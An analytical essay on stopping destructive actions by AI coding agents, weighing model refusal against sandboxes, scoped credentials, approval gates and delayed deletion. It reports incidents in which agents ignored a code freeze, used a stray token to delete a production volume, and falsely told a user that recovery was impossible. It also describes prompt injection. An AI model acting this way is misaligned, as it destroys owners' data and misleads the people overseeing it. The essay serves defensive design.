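# Stopping destructive actions by AI agents: model refusal versus limits on what actions can reach

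## Two places to stop a destructive action

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a database query or a payment order, the software around it carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next step. This lets agents do programming and office work, but it also lets them delete things. A destructive action is one that deletes, overwrites or irreversibly changes something of value without authorisation. Much of the difficulty is in telling whether an action is authorised, because the same command to empty a database table is routine maintenance if the owner wanted it empty and destructive if not.

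Developers can restrain an agent in two places. Model-layer controls are meant to stop the model from choosing a harmful action. They include its training, the rules in its instructions, and warnings in the text it reads. Downstream gates sit between the model's choice and its effect, and limit what the action can reach regardless of what the model chose.

### From the request to the deleted rows

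Suppose a developer has an agent open in a project with two databases, one for testing and one that serves customers (the production database), and types "clean up the test database". This could mean removing stale rows, emptying every table or restoring the original sample data. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether an agent exceeded its instructions. Under this rubric, a loose phrase can authorise a step, so "clean it up" covers tidying a file the agent has already touched. The agent also gets credit for telling the user about an extra step and how to revert it, but only if the step is reversible. When the developer types the request, no control can block anything yet, but naming the tables could save trouble.

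The harness is the software that runs the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. It then combines the developer's sentence with the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), descriptions of the tools, and any relevant files or earlier results. The combined prompt includes any rules such as "never drop a table without asking", along with anything hostile in the files. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) points out that current models do not rigorously separate the instructions in a prompt from the untrusted material beside them.

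Given all this, the model may inspect the tables first, ask which rows the developer means, decline, or write a tool call, such as a shell command that connects to a database and empties the orders table. Refusal is the model's decision not to take a step, and it includes stopping to ask first. Training and prompt rules only affect what the model writes, so they can't stop a call once the model has written it.

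A tool call is only text until the harness runs it, so the harness can check it first. A policy check compares the call with fixed rules. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a spending limit that blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Similar rules for a database might allow reads, require confirmation for deletions and block any command that removes a whole table. The harness can also hold the call until a person approves it.

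If the call passes, the harness starts a program to carry it out. A sandbox uses the operating system or a container (a sealed-off compartment for running programs) to limit which files and networks that program can reach. If the sandbox permits no connection to the production server, a command aimed at production fails, however the model wrote it. A check on the command's text is weaker in this respect because it may miss a deletion inside a script.

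The program then presents a credential, usually a password or token, to the database server. The server checks what the credential permits and has no record of what the developer typed. An agent's reach is everything its process and credentials can change, so if the credential belongs to an administrator of both databases, both are within reach. A scoped credential, which works only for the test database or only for reading, reduces that reach. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (2026), Google advises developers to give each agent its own service account, an identity for a program with its own permissions.

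Last, the server deletes the rows and makes the change durable. With delayed deletion, the server hides the rows at this step but erases them only days later, so the owner can still recover them. Time also passes between the decision to allow an action and its durable effect, and *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) treats that gap as a separate security problem. During the gap, someone may revoke the permission, or the name "test" may come to point to a different server. Shu proposes tying a single-use permission to the exact action and the conditions that justified it, then checking both again when the action takes effect.

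Anyone measuring these controls has to decide which stage of an action to count. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates unsafe written advice, tool calls that the model attempted and the system blocked, and changes that took place. Better training should reduce the attempts. A gate can prevent every database loss without reducing the attempts, so a test that counts only refusals will miss the gate's effect.

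### The controls, and one that fits neither side

The main controls on the model's side are training to refuse, rules in the prompt, and trained asking, where the model has learned to stop and check with the user before a risky step. The main gates are the sandbox, the scoped credential, the policy check, approval by a person, and delayed deletion. Trained asking and approval look alike to the user because both show a question on the screen. With trained asking, the question appears only if the model judges the step risky, whereas with an approval gate it appears every time a call meets the gate's conditions.

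A reviewer model is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. It falls between model refusal and limits on what actions can reach. Because it is separate from the agent, it can block a bad action the agent has chosen, but it is still a model and can misjudge. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this is meant to keep the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. Such a reviewer has been the default on most plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

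All of these controls can produce a false block, where they stop a legitimate action. An over-cautious model that refuses to empty a scratch table creates as much extra work for the developer as a badly written rule that blocks the same action.

### Four causes of a destructive step

An agent may destroy data through an honest mistake about the facts. For example, it may take a shared database for a test one, perhaps because a settings file labelled "test" holds the production address. Refusal training helps little here, since nothing in the prompt looks dangerous. A habit of looking up the server's real name before deleting would help more.

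In overreach, by contrast, the agent has the right goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, if the test database is locked, the agent might use an administrator's password it found in another file. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation, not capability, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent must infer it. Because the task itself is harmless, a survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), puts overreach in a separate category from both malice and ordinary policy violations. Model-layer controls look most promising here, because much of the evidence about what the user wanted is in the text the model reads.

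The third cause is a malicious user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. An insider tells it to apply a patch and "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The request looks routine, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to delete them. A gate can stop this only if it checks the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

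The fourth cause is prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if its user had given them. For example, a comment in a project file might contain an instruction to drop all database tables before running the tests. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, so David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

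Anthropic uses a similar list, but leaves out the malicious user and adds a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see such models in practice. The addition changes little for someone designing a gate, who already has to assume that injection may make the model's choice hostile.

| Control | Causes it addresses in principle | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
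| Training to refuse | Overreach; malice and injection in part | Mistakes with no visible warning sign; attacks that read like ordinary requests |
| Rules in the prompt | The same, for the steps a rule names | Injected text sits in the same prompt as the rule |
| Trained asking | Honest mistakes, overreach | A malicious user answers yes; a hijacked model may never ask |
| Reviewer model | Overreach and injection; mistakes and malice in part | Errors of its own |
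| Policy check | All four, for actions the rules cover | Cases the rule-writer did not foresee |
| Approval by a person | Honest mistakes, overreach, injection | A malicious user who approves their own request; an approver who has stopped reading |
| Sandbox, scoped credential | All four, outside the permitted reach | Anything inside that reach |
| Delayed deletion | All four | Payments and leaks; a credential that can also erase the hidden copy |

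The gates in the row for sandboxes and credentials work the same way whatever causes the destructive action, which is a major advantage. But an agent confined to the test database can still empty the wrong table in it. If a colleague kept two weeks of unrepeatable measurements there, they would be lost even though the production database was protected.

### The security ideas behind gates

These ideas predate language models. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that some legitimate user would write hostile programs, and proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. It must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyze and test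 completely. Anderson judged an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large to qualify. A reviewer model, with billions of learned parameters, is far too large as well.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two principles that such a monitor should enforce. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. Its stated purpose was to limit the damage from accident or error, so it covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", and Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of the same fault in agents that check permissions once at start-up and then act on an outdated "allow".

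*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in the directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for some optional output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the user could have given the compiler only files that the user was entitled to change.

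An agent that holds an administrator's credential and reads strangers' text is in the same position as the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should put their effort into safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) builds on the same three texts and describes a design in which a small deterministic mechanism has to authorise each action the model proposes.

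### How much may rest on refusal

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) makes the most radical case for gates. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, so training can teach the model to recognise and withhold it. Li and Zhao argue that an action's harm lies in how the authority it exercises relates to the authority the user granted. The action oversteps when it exercises any authority outside that grant. A good action accomplishes what the user intended, stays within the granted authority and is free of injected control. A score that records only whether the model refused cannot measure whether an action stayed within the granted authority. For example, an agent that tidies the test database with a credential for both databases has done the job and refused nothing, but it has used more authority than it was given. Because the text the model reads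 does not include what authority the user granted, Li and Zhao conclude that no amount of training can install this kind of safety.

That argument goes too far. The developer in the example typed "test", which is a good part of A. The model can read that in the prompt, but the database server cannot. Li and Zhao themselves list how to write A down for open-ended tasks as an open problem, and until somebody solves it, a gate enforces only a rough approximation of what the user wanted. Díaz and colleagues give the example of sending an email after reading a document. This is sometimes the task and sometimes theft, and a simple fixed rule has trouble telling which. A narrower version of the argument is still serious. Text in a prompt can misstate what the user granted, the model often has no independent way to check, and its training does not guarantee the right answer every time.

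Díaz and colleagues want both layers, and hold that defences relying on a model's judgement are inadequate alone for critical or irreversible actions. That leaves open how much of the protection against a given loss may rest on the model's refusal, and the answer may differ from one loss to another. Refusal alone may be enough for a scratch table that a script can rebuild in a minute. For the only copy of a company's customer records, the answer depends on how often the model takes the wrong step, how many of those steps a gate would catch, and how much legitimate work the gate would also block.

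## Replit and PocketOS: two deleted production databases

In July 2025 a coding agent built by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In April 2026 an agent running in Cursor, a code editor, deleted the database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. Both agents had rules in their prompts against acting like this without permission, and both owners eventually recovered their data. The owners and vendors published enough about what happened to examine what barriers each agent faced.

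### Replit, July 2025

Replit users build apps by telling an agent what they want, which they call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent nine days using Replit to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. By the eighth day, he was complaining that the agent invented data and test results. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was to change nothing.

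The freeze consisted only of written instructions to the agent, which nothing in Replit's software enforced. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes a file called replit.md, which told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven further warnings in capital letters. These may not all have concerned the freeze, since The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes the same number from a video in which Lemkin also complained about a database of 4,000 invented people.

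The agent then apparently ran `npm run db:push`, a project script that normally changes a database's structure to match the app's code. Lemkin found that the live records for 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were gone. Those counts come from the agent's output, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, though SaaStr repeats them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

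The agent could reach the live records because Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, which SaaStr admits its team never imagined. So every command the agent ran while experimenting could affect the customers' data, no matter what instructions it had been given.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Neon, whose database service Replit used, had described the mechanism days before the deletion. Replit creates a branch of the database from an earlier moment, runs it in a temporary environment with the code from that moment, and lets the user inspect the result. If the user accepts it, the branch replaces the current database. This works whether or not the agent knows about it, and according to SaaStr the agent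 had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. According to heise online, the app was a demo that contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have stopped trying to recover the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer.

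Replit responded within days. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Masad offered a refund and announced separate development and production databases and better rollback. The company also gave the agent access to its documentation and began work on a planning mode, in which a user can talk to the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed most of this but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze when the agent is working outside that mode. Lemkin had tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

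The separation is now a fixed part of the product. Replit's *Development and production* states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can usually read live data, but only through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test against a copy of production, and waits for approval.

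Some risks remain. If a column is renamed and the user fails to confirm that it is only a rename, the column's data will be lost. Replit's restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages, but an app may also use an outside database, whose connection details are stored among secrets that the agent can check. Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database address, so two apps and their published versions could share one database. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026.

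### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an AI agent deleted the company's production database on the afternoon of Friday, 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, Crane says the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, and had a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of its system.

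There the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to delete a volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, instead of reporting the problem. A volume is a disk attached to a service. Deleting it required an API token, which lets a program send commands to Railway. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.

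The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway accepted the token as valid and deleted the production volume and its attached backups. Crane says this took nine seconds. The request didn't name an environment, so neither a reader nor a filter could determine from its text whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

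Crane and Railway disagree about why a token for web addresses could delete a disk. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that the company had not warned of this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it. Crane's token had the widest setting, which covered the whole account, because the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

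Crane and Abdelwahab can both be right, because they mean different kinds of limit. The tokens that Abdelwahab lists for a customer's own scripts can be limited in where they work, while Crane wanted a token limited in what it could do. If the domains belonged to production services, a token confined to production would still have reached the production volume, and by Abdelwahab's description nothing would have stopped it from deleting that volume. Railway also has a token type with finer permissions, for outside apps acting on a user's behalf, but Crane was not using it.

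On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest Crane could find. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

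Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway then changed the API so that every deletion waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it. It also delayed the deletion of backups. On tokens, Abdelwahab promised only to review how the choice is presented.

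### What stood in the way at each step

| Step | What existed | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: the agent makes changes during a freeze | Instructions only | A mode in which the harness gives the agent no means of writing |
| Replit: its command reaches live records | Nothing | A separate development database, with a credential for that alone |
| Replit: the records are gone | A working rollback, which the agent denied | Recovery was already possible |
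| PocketOS: the agent chooses to delete a volume | Instructions in Cursor's prompt and the project's rules | Approval by a person, before any command that can delete |
| PocketOS: it searches for a token and finds one | No barrier in Crane's account | Keeping the token out of files the agent can read |
| PocketOS: Railway accepts the token | A gate, but far too wide | A token valid only for managing domains |
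| PocketOS: Railway deletes the volume | A 48-hour delay, in the dashboard only | The same delay in the API |

For Replit, the best single safeguard is to give the agent a database separate from production. This requires no judgement about whether a command is dangerous, and the agent can keep experimenting. An approval prompt might also have worked, but only if Lemkin had recognised `db:push` as a threat to live data, and he believed the production database was somewhere else.

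Limiting the token to domains would have helped PocketOS most, because the deletion request would have failed with an error. Delaying permanent deletion would have helped less, because the service would still have gone down until somebody pressed undo. But Crane contacted Railway's staff within ten minutes of the deletion, so with an undo button the outage could have ended on Friday afternoon.

A sandbox might have helped less than expected. It could have hidden the file containing the token, but only if someone had thought to exclude that file. A network filter would probably have had to let the agent contact Railway, because the task concerned a staging system there. One reply in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, said customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. That is true, but it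 relies on every developer remembering, and Crane did not know that this was a production key.

The PocketOS case has the least evidence about the harness. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which promises guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production systems, but he does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running a command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Gates in a harness can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran further commands. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrain the agent.

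The instructions also had a gap. One rule, as the agent later quoted it, forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a cloud host is not a git command. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane showed the rules file on screen, describes a broader ban on destructive commands, so the agent probably broke its instructions either way. Still, a list of forbidden commands may leave out a harmful one, whether it is a fixed rule in a gate or a sentence in a prompt.

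### The confessions

Both agents wrote what the press called a confession. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken.

These explanations are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did. A model asked about an earlier command answers from the text in front of it, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the command. The question may also supply the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin's question already said that the agent had deleted a whole database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed and repeated those points as a list. It also stated, just as fluently but wrongly, that nobody could restore the data.

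ServiceNow's interviewer made a similar point and asked Crane whether the PocketOS confession came from the original session or a fresh one. In a fresh session, the model would in effect have been interpreting someone else's transcript. Even an account from the original session needs checking against the log.

Some of what the agents wrote can be checked. The PocketOS request appears in both Crane's account and Railway's. It named no environment, which is consistent with the agent guessing wrongly about staging, but also with other explanations. The order of events in the Replit case is less certain than most retellings suggest. The agent wrote that it ran `db:push` because the database appeared empty. Either something else had already removed the records, or the database wasn't empty and a query had failed or gone to the wrong place. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data,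 but the published accounts take the order of events largely from the agent's own text. Which version is true matters a lot for training the behaviour away but little for choosing a gate, because a separate database would have protected the records in either case.

### Would better judgement have been enough?

The model failed when it found a stray credential and used it to delete a disk nobody had mentioned, although ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, concludes that the architecture was to blame and that the model "didn't fail". There is a serious case that a better model would have prevented the deletion.

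The agent had at least three chances to stop. It could have reported the mismatch, asked before using a token meant for something else, or looked up which environments used the volume. All three are ordinary good practice, and the information was available. Anthropic had already documented this tendency in February 2026, in a system card (a report on a model's tests) that noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in Opus 4.6. Papirus's *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* retells one of the card's examples, which closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. A user asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, where the model was not logged in. It searched the machine, found another person's access token and used it without asking.

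Developers can train against a behaviour that shows up in tests. The critique *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that the system card catalogued this behaviour without investigating what in training produced it, and that the remedy was to change the prompt in Claude Code. Crane's agent ran in Cursor, so that change would not have affected it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also deleted files it should have left alone.

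A third loss occurred on 26 February 2026, when Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The work used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from configuration files and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Claude advised keeping the two sites separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

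The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the run and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer. Claude unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production system. Claude then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the course site's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of homework and projects.

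No rule forbade the command, and the agent had said what it was about to do. Asking the user, Grigorev, would have changed little, because he was also wrong about what the command would delete. He didn't have the list of things marked for deletion, which included a production database. A more careful model would have printed that list and compared it with the request. Here too, better judgement could have prevented the loss, though it would have had to be judgement about facts.

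I therefore accept most of the opposing reading, since a sufficiently careful model would probably have prevented all three losses. But the owners had no way to check beforehand that they had such a model. Crane had deliberately paid for the flagship. Anthropic had judged it well aligned, with an overall rate of misbehaviour about as low as its predecessor's, and that may well have been accurate. Even a low rate leads to some deletions when many people run agents all day. We can't estimate the rate from these incidents either, because sessions in which the agent stopped and asked don't become viral posts.

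Gates deserve some of the same suspicion. Before the deletion, Railway already had narrower tokens and a 48-hour delay, and neither helped. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* (Abdelwahab), an earlier company post, had presented the delay as protection against this kind of accident, but a call to the API still deleted immediately. An agent that treats an obstacle as a problem to solve is fairly good at finding such gaps. But an engineer can also find and close a specific gap in a gate, whereas a promise of better judgement from the next model offers nothing comparable to inspect. Railway closed this gap within days for every customer, whichever model they use.

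Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with Grigorev, concludes that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. These limits can be narrower than a whole database, with permissions set for a single task.

### Recovery as a control

In all three cases the data survived because a copy existed where the agent's command could not destroy it. Unlike most gates, recovery lets the action through and limits how long the effect lasts, so it rarely blocks legitimate work. How good it is depends on how much recent data the newest surviving copy lacks and how long the owner needs to get running again. PocketOS was at first missing its most recent three months of data, and it recovered everything after about three days.

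**Delayed deletion** in Railway's dashboard keeps a volume for 48 hours after a user deletes it, according to Abdelwahab's earlier post. The server first checks that the user is an administrator and requires the second login step if the account has one. It then schedules the deletion and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, the server clears the scheduled time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it erases the disk when that time arrives. An error during the process also clears the scheduled time, so the data stays in place.

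The same post includes the code for the function that chooses between the two kinds of deletion. The function defaulted to the dangerous kind, deleting immediately unless the caller asked for a delay and the request included certain details about the user and the change. For a function that agents may call, a sensible default is to delay deletion unless someone with special authority asks for immediate erasure.

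Crane had demanded something stricter, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. That would have prevented the outage as well as the loss. It would also stop every automated script that routinely deletes test volumes, whereas a delay lets those scripts run as before. The delay does have small drawbacks. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) describes a Railway customer who saw a volume still listed after deletion, took this for a fault and kept repeating the command. The volume was still listed because the 48-hour window had not ended, and Railway had emailed a restoration link.

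A delay before deletion only helps if someone notices in time. Two days is plenty for a booking system but possibly too short for an archive that someone opens once a quarter. Delaying the deletion of a whole disk also doesn't help when an agent empties a table inside it, because the disk itself has not been deleted. To recover the table, the owner needs point-in-time restore, which rebuilds a database as it stood at a chosen moment. Replit's *Data recovery* describes this feature for production databases, going back 7 days on the Core plan and 28 on the Pro and Teams plans. It warns that restoring the database does not restore the app's code, or vice versa, so a user has to do both.

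**Deletion protection** is a setting that makes the cloud provider reject any request to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS after the loss. It works very well against honest mistakes, because `terraform destroy` would have stopped with an error at the database. It is weaker against overreach, because anyone with command-line access can remove it, as Grigorev concedes, and an agent that searched for a token to get past a credential mismatch might do that too. The setting protects much better if the agent's credential has no permission to change it.

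**Backups outside the agent's reach** are the last resort. A backup on a different machine is still within reach if the credential that can delete the original can also delete the backup. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane cites, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Grigorev had nightly snapshots, but AWS deleted them along with the database, as the request had specified. In both cases, a single request deleted the data and its backups.

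Grigorev got the data back because AWS's support staff found a snapshot that did not appear in the customer's console. The restoration took 24 hours and brought back 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. Grigorev had upgraded the support contract to get a faster reply, and the upgrade added about 10% to the monthly bill. The snapshot was hardly a control, since Grigorev did not know it existed, just as Crane had not known about Railway's off-site copies.

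Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, in storage that retains earlier versions of anything deleted. Every night, about an hour after the regular backup, a script builds a new database from it and runs a simple query to check that it works. The script then stops that database, so that only storage costs money, and deletes the previous day's copy. If a backup can't be restored, he finds out before he needs it. A backup made at 2 a.m. would still lack 21 hours of work by 11 p.m., roughly when the deletion happened. Grigorev has also stopped letting agents run Terraform. He now reads every plan and types the commands himself, which gives up much of the benefit of using an agent.

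## OpenAI Codex: training against data loss, with a sandbox underneath

Replit and Railway tightened their gates after customers lost data. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had both kinds of control before its best-known losses. OpenAI had trained the models to leave a user's work alone, and by default the operating system stopped the agent's commands from changing files outside the project. Even so, in July 2026 users reported losing files from their home folders and, in one case, a production database. OpenAI has published scores for the trained behaviour, so readers can compare what the company tested with what went wrong.

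### Training a model to leave the user's edits alone

Developers often edit files in a project while an agent is working on it. For example, a developer might change a settings file while the agent rewrites a payment module. If the agent notices the change and mistakes it for damage, it may run `git reset --hard`, which returns the project's files to the last committed version and erases the developer's edit.

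OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits like this. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a remedy that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behavior that earns a reward becomes more likely. During the attempts, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the coding model's work. The coding model earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also instructed the model, in the command-line version of Codex, to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

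OpenAI had been using this training for at least seven weeks by then. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes it for GPT-5.2-Codex and gives results from a new test of whether a model preserves the user's changes. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76. Scores improved with each model, but successive models differ in much more than one reward. The addendum doesn't compare the same model trained with and without the simulated user, so it doesn't show how much the simulated user contributed.

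The reward is also much narrower than the risk OpenAI describes. OpenAI warns that "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can conceal commands that delete a whole directory or overwrite a shared copy of the code. A model rewarded for leaving the developer's edits in place gets no direct practice in checking which directory a delete command points to. It might learn to be careful in general, or only to recognise edits.

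### What the sandbox permits

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer but can write only inside the workspace, the directory where the user started it. It has no internet access unless the user asks for it. The operating system enforces these limits. macOS uses a built-in feature called Seatbelt. Linux uses Landlock, which limits the files a program can touch, and seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the core of the system. Windows users can choose between a native sandbox and the Linux one. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, it works in a sealed container with the network off by default.

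A command in the sandbox starts with reduced permissions, and every program it launches inherits them. The same limit therefore applies whether the agent types a deletion directly or runs a script that calls other scripts to do it. If the agent runs a command to delete the user's home folder, the system blocks the deletion of anything outside the workspace.

The files inside the workspace have no such protection, because the agent needs to change them to do its job. The operating system can't distinguish a good edit from one that overwrites work the developer wanted to keep. According to a Codex guide on Mintlify, a documentation host, the sandbox protects the `.git` folder by default. The project's saved versions are in that folder and should survive, but edits the developer has not yet saved to git are not. OpenAI trained its models to preserve these edits. The sandbox mainly protects what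 is outside the workspace, so the work inside depends mainly on training.

A user can easily weaken this arrangement in two ways. The first is to start Codex in the home folder, which makes that folder the workspace, so the sandbox would let the agent delete what is in it. The second is to let commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical limits, from the approval step, which comes up when the agent needs to go beyond them. If a command fails in the sandbox, the user can approve running it with full access. Full Access mode, turned on with the `danger-full-access` setting, gives every command full access.

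### The destructive-actions test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports a destructive-actions test of three new models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Testers gave each model a task in an environment where they had adversarially planted user changes and other data for the model to preserve. The first score measures only whether the model avoided overwriting this data, while the second also requires a correct result.

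| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting, correct result | Overwrote something | Avoided overwriting, no correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The last two columns follow from the first two by subtraction, on the assumption that both scores are shares of the same runs.

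OpenAI describes Sol as remaining strong at avoiding overwrites and as matching GPT-5.5 on the combined measure. Both statements fit the numbers, but Sol overwrote protected data in 17 out of 100 runs, compared with 12 for GPT-5.5, an increase of about 40%. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined measure because it got the task right slightly more often in the runs where it overwrote nothing (53% against 50%). That measure counts a failed task and a lost file as the same failure, although a developer can retry a failed task and may never recover unsaved work. The first column is therefore more useful for choosing a model to work in a folder full of unsaved work. It shows that moving from GPT-5.5 to Luna more than doubles the overwriting.

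OpenAI does not report the number of runs alongside these scores, so it is unclear whether the small gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 is due to chance. With 100 independent runs per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05, as large as the difference itself. With 1,000 runs per model, it would be about 0.016, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The scores also come from deliberately difficult set-ups, so they do not show that Sol damages something in one out of six ordinary sessions.

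For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also dropped the extra prompting that urged caution about overwriting, which it had used when testing and deploying earlier models. It relied on training instead, aiming to give the model more autonomy. If GPT-5.5's 0.88 was measured with the cautious prompt, the two scores reflect a change in prompt as well as a change in model. In that case 0.83 is a fairly good result, because training alone achieved most of what training and prompting had achieved together. OpenAI doesn't report what Sol scores with the old prompt restored, which users would want to know. If the prompt recovers the missing 0.05 without much reducing the work the model finishes, dropping it was a mistake.

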